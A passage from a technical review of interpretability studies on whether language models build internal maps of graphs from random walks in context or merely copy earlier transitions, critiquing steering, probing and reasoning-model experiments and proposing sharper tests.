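Here h₀ and h₁ are the average activations at the start and end, and u₀ and u₁ are their coordinates on the graph. At each step, the researchers put the new activation at the last word, run the remaining layers and record the predictions. They average over five prompts and use up to 50 random pairs of locations for each graph.

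As the activations move along the surface, the predictions pass through the intermediate locations in order. Moving from the top of a column to the bottom mainly changes the predicted vertical position, and moving along a row mainly changes the horizontal position. Wurgaft and colleagues call this factored control, meaning that each coordinate of the surface controls one dimension of the graph and has little effect on the other. On the cylinder, one coordinate moves the prediction around a ring and the other moves it from rim to rim.

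Along the straight line, the predictions match the start location for a while and then jump to the end location without passing through the locations in between. Wurgaft and colleagues call this teleportation.

### Why straight lines make the predictions jump

If ten words lie on a ring, the straight line between two opposite words passes through the centre, which is equally far from all ten, and never comes close to the words between them on the ring. The 5×5 grid has a similar problem because its activations form a dome, so a straight line from one edge to the other passes underneath the middle.

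But jumps don't require a curved map. Suppose the activations contain no map, and each word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. An activation halfway between the vectors for "apple" and "math" is 0.71 away from each of them and 1.22 away from every other word's vector. A straight path would again lead directly from one word to the other.

Steering along a fitted surface would probably work with such vectors too. The surface is fitted using the true coordinates, so a path along a row must pass through that row's words in order. If each word's vector triggers the right predictions, those predictions will appear in the same order. The smooth path and the independent control could then come from the coordinates the researchers supplied rather than from the model's own arrangement.

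The same problem affects a correlation that Wurgaft and colleagues report between activations and predictions. They fit a second surface to the model's output probabilities, again using the true coordinates, and compare distances along the two surfaces. The correlation is 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder. But distances along any two surfaces fitted this way would tend to correlate, because a path along a row from the first word to the fourth has to pass through the second and third. If the steps between neighbours are about equally long, the whole path is about three times as long as one step, wherever the points lie.

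The output probabilities show how much the coordinates contribute to the fitted surface. Wurgaft and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. Adjacent words on a grid, such as "car" and "box", never share a neighbour, so the correct predictions after them are at distance 1. The predictions after "apple" and "math", in opposite corners, are also at distance 1. The correct predictions after "car" and "opera", which are two steps apart and share two neighbours, are closer, at 0.71 (own calculation). By this measure, the correct predictions don't form a grid in which adjacent words are close together. The fitted surface forms one because it connects the points in grid order.

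The same paper reports a lower correlation that is better evidence of a real arrangement. Wurgaft and colleagues also compare distances along the output surface with straight-line distances between the activations, and the straight-line distances don't depend on the supplied coordinates. The correlation is 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. They present these values as a sign that straight lines distort the structure, but the values also show that words far apart on the graph tend to have activations far apart.

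The two steering methods also differ in more than the shape of their paths. Along the surface, the researchers replace only the 64 principal components and keep the rest of the prompt's own activation. They replace the entire activation along the straight line, which discards what the prompt contributed outside those 64 dimensions. That loss could cause some of the unnatural predictions on the straight path. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would isolate the effect of curvature.

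Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on knowing the true structure, and say that one that didn't would apply more widely. They also ran a reverse test, searching for activations that produce a chosen sequence of predictions and checking whether those activations follow the fitted curve. A match in this test is harder to attribute to supplied coordinates, because the search starts from a straight line. However, they report results for weekdays, months, letters and ages, whose structure the model learned in training, and not for the grid or the cylinder.

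### Whether steering refutes the by-product view

The experiments of Park and colleagues show that the directions in the PCA plots affect the model's predictions, which refutes one version of the by-product view. The steering results don't refute another version, that the model doesn't use the closeness of words in the grid to choose the next word, because the same directions also encode the identity of the current word.

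The induction circuit could produce the steering results from word identity alone. In step 3, the induction head compares the current word with the marks at earlier positions. If a change to the activations makes "apple" resemble "opera", the head attends to positions marked "preceded by opera" and copies "box", "rock", "plane" and "egg". This moves the prediction to the new node, even though the head has only applied the copying rule.

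This explanation requires the change to come before the induction heads act. Park and colleagues do not say which layer they changed. Wurgaft and colleagues made their changes at layer 28, and much of the copying may be finished by then. If so, the average activation for "opera" already contains the next words that the induction heads have copied, and steering replaces them with another word's copied next words, which also requires no map. The 25 averages for the 5×5 grid differ in at most 24 directions, so 64 dimensions have room for both each word's identity and its copied next words.

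The two-component result is harder for the identity explanation to account for. In the toy model, the first two components account for about 37% of the variance between words, and changing only those two leaves the activation closer, on average, to the old word than to the new one (own calculation). A head that matched the closest word would therefore mostly keep predicting the old word's neighbours, yet Llama switched to the new word's neighbours 57% of the time. Perhaps the first two components carry more of a word's identity in Llama than in the toy model, which is plausible after many layers of mixing. Or Llama may use positions in the grid separately from word identity. Measuring how much of the variance between words these components account for at the changed layer would help to decide between the two explanations.

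On balance, the results fit copying with some influence from the grid directions, and the model could produce them without using a map. The case for copying is stronger because Arditi chose the heads by their behaviour on random tokens and then showed that accuracy depends on them. The steering experiments show that certain directions matter, but they don't separate the effect of a word's position from that of its identity.

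Combining the two methods would be more decisive. Researchers could move the activation for "apple" to the place of "opera" in an early layer and switch off the induction heads at the same token position. If the predictions still shifted towards the neighbours of "opera", some other part of the model would be using the changed activation. The effect of the grid directions would depend on the copying circuit if the shift disappeared.

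Another test would fit the surface without one word, such as "car", and then steer to the empty spot where that word belongs. If the model uses positions, it should predict the neighbours of "car", which are "bird", "house", "box" and "rock". If the activation there is only a blend of those four words, copying would produce the words that follow them, such as "apple", "milk", "mango" and "opera". These two sets of predictions never overlap on a grid, so the result would be easy to interpret.

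## Tests in which copying earlier transitions is not enough

The ordinary graph tracing task can't distinguish copying from knowledge of the graph, because both predict the same words once the walk has crossed each link. A better test needs a context that leaves out a transition but contains enough information to infer it, so that the two give different predictions. Deleting a link from the graph doesn't achieve this. If a walk on the grid from the first section never steps between "car" and "box", the copying rule won't predict "box" after "car", but a reader who drew a map from the walk would also conclude that the two words aren't linked.

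*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* reports an experiment that doesn't rule out copying earlier transitions. The researchers inserted five-word test walks late in a 1,024-word walk on a 6×6 grid. In one condition, no four-word stretch of a test walk appeared anywhere else in the context, so the model couldn't replay a longer sequence. In a second condition, the whole test walk also appeared once near the start. Valid next words scored almost the same in both conditions, and the researchers infer that the model uses a learned representation of the graph and doesn't rely solely on copying.

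But the copying rule works on single steps. A walk of this length crosses each of the grid's 120 directed links about 8.5 times on average, and the extra test walk adds one crossing to a few of them (own calculation). Copying therefore also predicts almost no difference.

### A grid hidden behind 64 words

A stronger test in the same paper uses a 4×4 grid. Each node stands for a category, such as animals, food or furniture-like household objects, and has four words from that category. The walk moves between nodes, and at each step the prompt shows one of the current node's four words, chosen at random. The prompt contains up to 2,048 of these words and does not identify the nodes.

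Suppose one node has the words "rain", "snow", "wind" and "cloud", and a neighbouring node has "dog", "horse", "mouse" and "goat". Sixteen pairs of words can then represent a step from the first node to the second. The researchers left particular pairs, such as "rain dog", out of the context, which could still include "snow dog" and "rain horse". Anyone who had worked out that the two nodes are neighbours would know that "dog" can follow "rain".

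The whole grid allows 768 directed word pairs, so each appears about 2.7 times on average in 2,048 words, and about 7% would be missing by chance (own calculation). The absence of a pair is therefore weak evidence that it is forbidden.

The researchers tested the base version of Gemma-2-27B and compared the logits of words from neighbouring nodes with those of words from other nodes. They measured differences between conditions with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The model separated neighbours from non-neighbours far better with a long context than within the first 64 words (d = 2.7). It still did far better than in the short context when the test walk contained a withheld pair (d = 2.2), though not as well as on ordinary test walks in a long context (d = 0.78 between those two conditions). This gap suggests that seeing the exact pair still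 helps, as we would expect from literal copying.

The strength of this evidence depends on which words the score includes. The paper defines the score over all neighbours of the current word and gives no separate definition for withheld pairs. A word on this grid has between 8 and 16 valid successors. If the score includes all of them, literal copying of the other successors could keep it high even if the model gave "dog" no support. Comparing the logit of the withheld word alone with the logits of words from non-neighbouring nodes would show whether the model supports the withheld word.

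### Straightening

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* also asks whether the activations follow a straighter path as the model learns the grid. For a sequence of activations x₁, x₂, … at one layer, the step from one word to the next is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ. The curvature at that point is the angle between consecutive steps:

cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) )

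A straight path has an angle of 0° and a complete reversal 180°. Unrelated vectors of equal length give 120°, because each step away from a point partly undoes the step towards it (own calculation). The researchers average the angle over the test walk. Straightening is the average at the first layer minus the average at a later one, so a positive value means the path has become straighter with depth.

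In layers 15 to 25, test walks were straighter after a long context than after a short one. The effect was 0.75 standard deviations on the 6×6 grid, 1.16 on the hidden grid, and 0.6 for walks with withheld transitions. Across five context lengths on the 6×6 grid, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the neighbours' logits and at 0.87 with the gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. These correlations are weak evidence because there are only five points, and almost any two quantities that rise with context would correlate strongly.

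Straightening also doesn't require a map. If every word has its own unrelated vector and a previous-token head adds the preceding word's vector to each activation, the angle falls from 120° to 90°. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so they don't explain why straightening grows with context. Induction heads could, because as they copy more of the valid next words into each activation, the activations along a walk share more vectors. If each activation held its own word's vector plus the average of its four neighbours' vectors, a straight stretch in the middle of a large grid would have an angle of about 102° (own calculation). The same copying would then increase both straightening and the neighbours' logits.

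The researchers made no causal interventions. In their question-and-answer tasks, adding examples did not make the path through the answer any straighter, so they don't regard straightening as a general sign that a model has learned from its context.

### Copying from similar words

Even if Gemma does favour the withheld words themselves, a looser form of copying could explain it. At "rain", the model could match an earlier word with a similar meaning, such as "snow", and predict what followed it. Or, because "horse" followed "rain" earlier, it could raise the probability of other animals. Both methods can lead to "dog" because the words in each node share a category, so the model can use similarities it learned in training.

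This would give the model many earlier transitions to copy. Once it treats all weather words alike and all animal words alike, the task becomes the ordinary 4×4 graph tracing task, in which a walk of this length crosses each directed link about 43 times.

Language models have attention heads that behave in this way. Olsson and colleagues found that some of the heads that copy random text also complete patterns whose parts are only similar, such as the same word in English and French. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a word instead of its exact tokens. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages mainly harms tasks such as translating a list of words, while doing the same to the token-copying heads mainly harms exact copying. Nobody has shown that concept induction heads or similar ones drive Gemma's predictions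 on the hidden grid, but that experiment provides all the information such heads would need.

If each node had four unrelated words, the model could not rely on relationships between words that it learned in training. If it still favoured withheld pairs, it must have grouped the words by which other words appear near them in the prompt. Neighbour mixing could contribute to this grouping, because words from the same node follow the same set of words and so receive similar additions to their activations. The grouping would be a real inference about hidden nodes, although it requires no knowledge of how the nodes fit together as a grid.

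A test of the links themselves could include steps from the animal node to the weather node but none in the opposite direction. Copying what came after similar words wouldn't produce an animal after "rain", because no animal word would have directly followed a weather word. A model that treats links as two-way would still predict animals there. The test would have to come early in the prompt, since after dozens of visits to the weather node without a step to the animal node, a careful reader would conclude that the link is one-way.

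### Between literal copying and full inference

The hidden grid is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. Dai, Gao and colleagues studied how pretrained models predict such sequences in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). They used only four hidden states and up to eight symbols, but they changed the models' activations to see which calculation affected the output.

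Dai and colleagues compared several calculations in tests on Qwen-3-1.7B. A bigram rule predicts the next symbol from the current one, as the copying rule does. A "soft n-gram" adds up contributions from the last few symbols (four in this test), with weights estimated from the context. The researchers trained probes to read each calculation's result from the model's activations. They then altered the activations so that the probe gave a different result, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match.

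When the current symbol was a poor guide to the hidden state, changing the soft n-gram result affected the prediction, but changing the bigram result had essentially no effect. The probe could still read the bigram result well. When the current symbol almost identified the state, both changes affected the prediction. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use short-window approximations rather than statistically optimal inference.

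The soft n-gram result changed in this test is a set of next-symbol scores, so the test may have succeeded partly because those scores resemble the model's output, whatever calculation produced that output. The failure of the bigram change is more informative because it shows that a model can do more than repeat what followed the current symbol earlier.

On the hidden grid, each word belongs to exactly one node, so the current word alone identifies the node. In this respect the grid resembles the sequences for which a one-symbol rule was enough. Gemma's task is harder because some word pairs are missing, whereas Dai and colleagues did not withhold pairs. Their work makes it plausible that the model uses richer statistics than literal copying without representing the whole grid.

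They also found a representation in OLMo-2-1B that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The probe accurately recovered the ideal estimate of the hidden state, but replacing the entire activation at the last position with one from another sequence didn't move the prediction towards the expected answer.

### Two graphs in one prompt

To distinguish copying from knowledge of the graph, Kowalyshyn and colleagues built prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 100-word segments, each taken from a walk on either a 4×4 grid or a ring of sixteen words. The mixture ratio ρ is the probability that a segment comes from the ring.

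They argue that a model that infers graphs should need more evidence for a complex graph than for a simple one, while a model that copies should need the same amount for both. They measure complexity by the number of bits needed to list a graph's edges, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. Curves fitted to the model's accuracy implied a penalty for complexity, and the model learned the ring from less context. Its accuracy on the grid also started to rise later when more of the prompt came from the ring.

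Copying can account for both patterns. The two graphs have the same number of words, so the bit count reflects only the number of edges. With fewer edges, the ring repeats each transition 1.5 times as often as the grid in a walk of the same length, which is the ratio of 96 to 64. When half of the segments come from the ring, the context needs about twice as many words to include the same number of grid transitions. Comparing graphs with the same number of edges but different shapes would separate complexity from repetition.

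#### Both graphs in the activations

As mentioned earlier, Kowalyshyn and colleagues found both graphs in the activations, in separate planes at right angles. They saw this in layer 26 at ρ = 0.5 and a length of 1,400 words, in a version where the grid and the ring use the same sixteen words. They argue that an induction circuit would instead produce a single blend of the two graphs.

PCA always produces components at right angles, so the only evidence here is that each graph is visible separately. The toy model of neighbour mixing gives some support to Kowalyshyn and colleagues' argument. If the model averaged over grid and ring neighbours together, it would favour patterns that are fairly smooth on both graphs at once, and its plots might show neither graph clearly. They did not run that comparison, and they list measuring the angles between the observed planes and the ideal ones as a next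 step.

The paper's numerical measure doesn't support the claim that the ring becomes clearer with context. The normalised energy, where a higher value means a worse match, goes from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 at 1,400 words. The second value has an uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest reading is that nothing changed. Both values are below the 1.07 that equidistant points would give (own calculation), so some ring structure was present at both lengths.

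#### Moving activations from one context to another

Each causal test used two 1,400-word prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that end in the same word. The researchers ran the model on one prompt and replaced the activation at its last word with the activation from the other prompt. The score is the average logit of the word's neighbours in the graph that supplied the activation, minus the average for its neighbours in the other graph. An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means the model's predictions shifted completely to the graph that supplied the activation.

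They also looked separately at "held-out" neighbours, whose links had not appeared in the prompt that received the activation.

| Layer | Effect of the replacement | Score for held-out neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The effect has to approach 1 in the last layers. After the final layer, the activation at the last word completely determines the prediction, so replacing it there swaps one prediction for the other. A value of 0.987 two layers from the end is therefore weak evidence of how the model arrived at its prediction.

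The held-out result does not rule out copying, because the prompt that supplied the activation still contained the links missing from the prompt that received it. A 1,400-word grid walk crosses each directed link about 29 times, so induction heads could easily have copied the right words into the activation before the researchers moved it. A fair test would withhold the same links from both prompts.

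Kowalyshyn and colleagues also subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts, and added multiples of the difference to new ring prompts. Adding five times the difference moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same size moved it by 2%, and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels had almost no effect.

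Because the same vector works across many prompts, it must carry something common to grid walks. That could be a general signal that the context is a grid, or the average next-word prediction if the words kept their places from prompt to prompt. Only the grid walks favour the middle words, so the vector might just raise the logits of those words, and neither control rules this out. The vector worked much less well on specific held-out links, which fits a broad signal better than a detailed map.

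Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that neither copying nor inference about the graph is enough alone, and that the two work together. The model may well combine them, but copying could explain most of these results. The separate planes at ρ = 0.5 are the hardest result to explain by copying.

### Transformers trained on grids

Researchers can control far more when they train a model from scratch. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on a million 4×4 grids. Every grid had new two-letter names for its nodes, so the models couldn't memorise where a name belonged. The walks included compass directions, as in "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd".

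One can use the directions to infer links that the walk has never crossed. For example, going north, west and south from "aa" leads to "dd", directly west of "aa", so one step east from "dd" must lead back to "aa". The copying rule can't supply this answer because nothing has followed "dd" yet.

The Foraging Model learned to continue random walks. Two other models learned to read a walk and then output a shortest path between two given nodes. The first, SP-Hamiltonian, trained on walks that visited every node exactly once. Each walk therefore crossed only 15 of the grid's 24 links, and a shortest path could need any of the other nine. The researchers produced the second, SP-Random Walk, by further training a copy of SP-Hamiltonian on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

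| Model | Task | Accuracy on 4×4 grids | Accuracy on 5×5 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Next step of a walk | Above 96% after 30 steps | 98.3% |
| SP-Hamiltonian | Shortest path | 100% with walks through all 16 nodes, 0% with other lengths | 3.6% on paths between opposite edges |
| SP-Random Walk | Shortest path | Above 97% | 42.2% on average, 78% on paths between opposite edges |

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that models trained on random walks learn a map that generalises, while those trained on shortest paths learn more brittle methods. The two columns of results alone don't establish this, because a whole path is harder to produce than one valid step. It is fairer to compare the path models with and without further training on random walks, since both have the same task. Training on the varied walks improved generalisation considerably.

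The Foraging Model's activations also contain a map. By layer 8 of 12, a linear probe could predict a node's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. In the last two layers, nodes clustered by their available moves, with the four middle nodes in a single cluster. The model apparently first represents position, then converts it into the information needed for the next step.

To find out when the model finished using the directions, the researchers set the activations of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer. On loops of four or more steps, the Foraging Model failed when they did this in early layers but closed the loop every time when they did it at layer 8 or later. By then it had moved what it needed from the direction words into other activations. In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually across the layers, so these models kept using the direction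 words. This difference may again come from the tasks, because a shortest path requires many decisions and a model might return to the directions for each one even if it had built a map.

Baumgartner and colleagues also report that the Foraging Model's accuracy is 100% after two or three steps, falls to 71% at around 11, and rises again with longer contexts. At first the model tends to reverse its last move, but this tendency fades. They interpret the pattern as a switch from a simple rule to a map, with accuracy dipping in between.

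A single well-informed strategy could produce the same pattern. Early in a walk, the context doesn't show where the grid's edges are, and going back is the only move certain to be valid. As the edges become clear, a good predictor of random walks should spread its probability evenly over the valid directions. Around step 11, many of those directions lead to unvisited nodes, whose random names can't be predicted. Scoring only moves to visited nodes would show how much of the dip comes from these names.

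### Recognising an environment or learning it

The names in these experiments are new each time, but the layout is always a square grid. A model can therefore store the layout in its weights and use the context only to fit names to places. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, provide useful terms for this. In environment recognition, a model has already learned a predictor pₑ for each training environment e, and the context tells it which one to use:

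p(next | context) = Σₑ p(e | context) · pₑ(next)

In environment learning, the model estimates the rules from the context. It divides the number of times the current situation led to a given outcome by the number of times the situation occurred.

Applying the copying rule to a walk is a form of environment learning, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be only memorisation of the context. Their distinction between learning and recognising an environment thus concerns where the information comes from, and a model can learn a new environment from context without having a map of it. The Foraging Model both recognises and learns, since it recognises the layout and learns the names.

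Wang and colleagues derive upper limits on the error of each method in a new environment. For environment learning, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of the context, but it is larger for more complex environments. For recognition, part of the limit is the mismatch between the new environment and the closest one in training, which more context does not reduce.

Their experiments with simulated mazes fit this account. They trained one model on 32,000 mazes and another on 128, with the same total number of video frames, and asked each to predict the next frame. They scored image quality in decibels (higher is better). After 10,000 frames of context in an unfamiliar maze, the model trained on 32,000 mazes scored 24.65 and the other scored 21.52. In familiar mazes, the first scored 25.05 and the second 26.00. Shuffling some of the frames in the context also did more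 harm to the model trained on 32,000 mazes, as expected if it relied more on the context. But the model trained on 128 mazes still improved by about four decibels with context in unfamiliar mazes, so the difference between the models is one of degree.

Longer training can also shift a model away from learning in context. In a simpler task with a weighted pole on a cart, Wang and colleagues found that an early version of a model trained on four environments handled new environments better than the final version. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports a similar decline in small transformers that label handwritten characters. When each character had a fixed label throughout training, the models got better at using new labels from the context early on, then got worse as they memorised the fixed ones. When the labels changed in every sequence, all the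 models eventually used the context almost perfectly.

### A grid stored in the weights

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies the extreme case in which the context contains no new information about the layout. Transformers with one or two layers read moves (left, right, up or down) on a fixed lattice, where each walk must reach a given endpoint after 20 steps. The layout and endpoint are the same in every sequence, so the models learn them in training, and the context adds only the walker's current position.

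After the attention step, the activations encode the elapsed time and the walker's average displacement per step in each direction. An attention head can compute that average by attending equally to all earlier moves. Later parts of the network convert these values into probabilities for the next move. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, predicted the moves equally well but had no separate stage representing position. So good predictions don't guarantee that researchers can find a map in the network, even when the task requires it to track position.

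### What this implies for pretrained models

Models trained from scratch show that a transformer can use inferred positions when the training task rewards it, but not that Llama or Gemma does so on word walks. Baumgartner and colleagues trained their models only on a million grids with compass directions, while a pretrained model learned from ordinary text and has to interpret an unlabelled list of words. The two kinds of GPT-2 model also show that the same architecture can learn different methods depending on its training, so it is risky to assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another.

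They are more useful as a source of tests. For example, Dai and colleagues first found that a small transformer trained on one hidden Markov model used a short window of recent symbols, then checked separately whether a pretrained model did something similar.

The loop test could use the same approach. Pretrained models have learned what "north" and "east" mean, so researchers could give Llama a walk with directions and ask which word completes a loop that the walk hasn't closed before. Literal copying would fail. Copying from similar words would also fail if the words in the walk were unrelated.

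A second test, which doesn't use directions, could check whether a model recognises a familiar layout. Researchers could withhold one link from a grid and one from an irregular graph in which every word has the same number of neighbours as on the grid. A model that recognises grids should give the missing neighbour a higher probability on the grid than on the irregular graph, while a model that only copies earlier transitions should show no difference.

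## Using the learned graph for a new task

Lepori and colleagues tested in two ways whether a model can use the learned graph once the walk has ended. In one test, the model has to continue the walk after a little other text. In the other, it has to apply a new rule to the grid, one that the walk never follows. They ran both tests on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, and concluded that the models largely don't use the learned representations, even though these can be decoded.

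### Answering after a delay

Chat models read text divided into turns. In the "prefilled" condition, the researchers put the walk at the start of the model's own turn, so the model only has to continue the walk. In the "instruction" condition, the walk is in the user's message, and the model has to write a short label before it gives the next word, so a few tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer. The design follows 2024 work by Hu and Frank, who found that language models do worse when they have to delay a prediction.

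Lepori and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 placements of the words for each shape. The models reliably gave a valid next word when the walk was in their own turn, but struggled when it was in the user's message. Their activations matched the shape about equally well in both conditions, if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. Lengthening the context to 1,500 words did not help.

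As in Arditi's experiments with the induction heads off, a good arrangement is not enough for a correct answer. However, a model that relied on the copying rule would fail in the same way. If the walk ends with "opera" in the model's own turn, an induction head at "opera" attends to the words that followed it earlier. In the instruction condition, the latest token is the label, so the same head would attend to whatever followed the label. The model would need an extra step to go back to "opera" and retrieve the words that can follow it.

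One could check this by reading the model's prediction at the last word of the walk, which is still inside the user's message. High accuracy there would mean the model computes the next step but doesn't carry it over to its own turn.

### A rule that the walk does not contain

The second test is the adaptive world modelling task. Lepori and colleagues illustrate it with a 3×3 grid.

```
city   ink    toy
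air    baby   zoo
wing   cat    jam
```

The prompt contains an instruction to complete the pattern and then a walk that ends with "toy", "ink", "city", "air". Two solved examples follow, in which the input "ink" has the output "cat", and "toy" has "jam". The last line gives the input "city" and leaves the output blank. In both examples the output is two rows below the input, so the answer is "wing".

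The actual tests used lines and larger grids. The researchers tried a one-step and a two-step rule on every shape, and on the 5×5 grid they also tried a rule of two steps in one direction and one in the other. Most prompts had ten solved examples, but those for the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid had six because only eight such pairs exist.

All the open models did poorly. The best results were on the 4×4 grid, at about 40% for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

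For one-step rules, a model can often guess the answer, because it is always a neighbour of the input and the walk shows which words are neighbours. On the 16-word line, 15 words have a next word. The first has only one neighbour, so a guess is always right. The other 14 have two, so a guess is right half the time. The average accuracy is (1 + 7)/15, or 53.3%. The same calculation gives the other baselines.

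| Shape | Possible inputs | Accuracy from guessing a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Line of 16 | 15 | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 | 24 | 52.1% |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 33.3% |
| 5×5 grid | 20 | 31.2% |

This guess never works for a two-step rule, but on the 4×4 grid another guess does just as well. The inputs come from the top two rows and the outputs from the bottom two, so no word appears in two examples. Six examples use up twelve words and the question uses a thirteenth. A model that picked one of the three remaining words would be right 33% of the time without reading the walk (own calculation). The models achieved 40%, only about seven points above what guessing gives for either rule.

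A slightly more capable method would do far better, scoring about 80% (own calculation). The model would keep only those of the three words that are two links away from the input, and guess if more than one was left. It would need a record of which words are neighbours, but not of their layout in rows and columns. The open models also scored well below 80%.

On the 5×5 grid, a model that only ruled out words that had already been outputs would score only about 7% on the two-step rule (own calculation), so that grid is the better test of whether a model uses the walk.

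### Why the open models fail

Lepori and colleagues first checked whether the models could learn the rule when given the coordinates directly. They replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, such as 0 0 for "city". Accuracy was much higher, and on the 4×4 grid some models exceeded 75% for one-step and two-step rules. Difficulty learning a rule from examples therefore can't fully explain the models' failure with the walk.

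But the list of coordinates also removes what may be the hardest part of the task, which is working out rows and columns from a walk that shows only which words are neighbours. With coordinates, the model only has to add 2 to a number and find the matching entry.

The researchers next compared the activations of the same words in the last stretch of the walk and in the solved examples. They divided the normalised energy in the examples by that in the walk and found the arrangement was weaker in the examples. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't carry what it learned about the grid over to the new task.

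Neighbour mixing predicts the same result, because a previous-token head always adds the vector of a neighbouring word in the walk, whereas the preceding tokens in the examples are labels such as "Input:". Some of the difference may also be noise. Most words occur only once or twice in the examples, and averages over so few activations are closer to being equidistant from one another.

Gemma 3 27B did no better with 1,500 words of context, or with the whole task in the user's message. The test with longer context matters because some of the original walks were short. OLMo 2's walk on the 4×4 grid was only 100 words long, enough to cross each directed link about twice on average, so it may have missed some links.

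Accuracy also remained poor when the researchers put three rounds of the task before the question. Each round had a 500-word walk on the same 5×5 grid, with the words in the same places, and three solved examples.

### Reasoning models on lines and grids

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can work out a graph in text without relying on the arrangement of their activations. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. For the grids, each model read a walk of 1,500 words, and for the lines, it read 1,500 pairs of neighbours.

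Many of these models did markedly better than the open ones, mainly on lines, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at predicting the next word, especially on grids, so the drop wasn't caused by an inability to follow a walk there.

Lines are also much easier than grids to solve in writing. A model can list the neighbours of the input, then the neighbours of those. Guessing among the words two links away scores 57% on a 16-word line but only 25% on a 4×4 grid (own calculation). Writing out the whole line is also easy because each word has at most two neighbours, whereas in a grid the model must fit every word into a row and a column at once. The collapse may therefore reflect a harder search problem rather than a difference in what the models represent.

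Follow-up tests on the two Gemini models suggest that the layout was the main difficulty. Both models answered almost perfectly when given coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. The scoring was lenient because it accepted any answer that named the right grid, even if the words were in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid and that the examples map one position to another raised accuracy but did not make it perfect.

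The benefit of the written steps is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse at both tasks when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with its reasoning switched off, and much better when it had to predict the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written steps the model has to rely on its activations, which may be more accurate than its reasoning.

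### Mazes described in the prompt

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, described the graph in the prompt, so the model did not have to learn it from a walk. Each graph was a maze of between 5×5 and 9×9 cells, and the model had to write the shortest path between opposite corners. One version of the prompt listed every pair of linked cells. The other drew the maze in text characters, with symbols for walls and open cells.

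The table gives the accuracy on 50 mazes of each size when the prompt told the model to think step by step.

| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, picture | 7×7, list | 7×7, picture | 9×9, list | 9×9, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |

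Without that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 8% of the 5×5 mazes from the list and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none. Li and colleagues conclude that the models depend on a particular format and have no robust spatial world model, because a model that had one should do equally well with either description.

When the mazes were shown as pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini both scored 32% to 34% on 5×5 mazes and 16% on 7×7 mazes, with or without the instruction to think step by step. Two different models would be unlikely to match so closely unless something other than their ability limited their scores. The scoring method may be the cause, because it accepts only a path identical to the reference solution, even though the mazes contain loops and can have more than one valid route.

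In another test, models answered four questions about distances in a maze, with the fourth repeating the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to redo its whole search, while Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes referred back to its earlier analysis. On 5×5 mazes, DeepSeek-Chat was right 50% of the time at first and 84% on the repeat, so it often gave two different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues interpret these results as a general failure to build up spatial knowledge. But whether a model repeats its search or quotes its earlier answer doesn't show whether it has a map of the maze. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is purely behavioural, and that the models may encode the layout internally without using it consistently.

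The success with lists is the more useful result for graphs learned from a walk. Gemini 2.5 Flash could plan a route on a 5×5 maze using only a list of its links, and a long walk contains the same kind of information, scattered and repeated. Researchers could give the reasoning models a list of neighbours instead of the walk and ask the two-step question again. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean the models had trouble collecting the links, while continued low accuracy would mean they had trouble turning links into rows and columns.

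### Solved demonstrations from other graphs

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues reported that models get much better at the two-step task if the prompt first shows them solved examples of the whole task on other graphs. Each demonstration consists of a walk, several pairs that illustrate the rule, and a final pair with its answer. The same pool of fruit names appears throughout, but every demonstration puts them in different places, so the model can't copy the answer from an earlier graph. The number of demonstrations ranges from 0 to 32, and the question that follows them stays the same. With no demonstrations, the task is essentially that of Lepori and colleagues.

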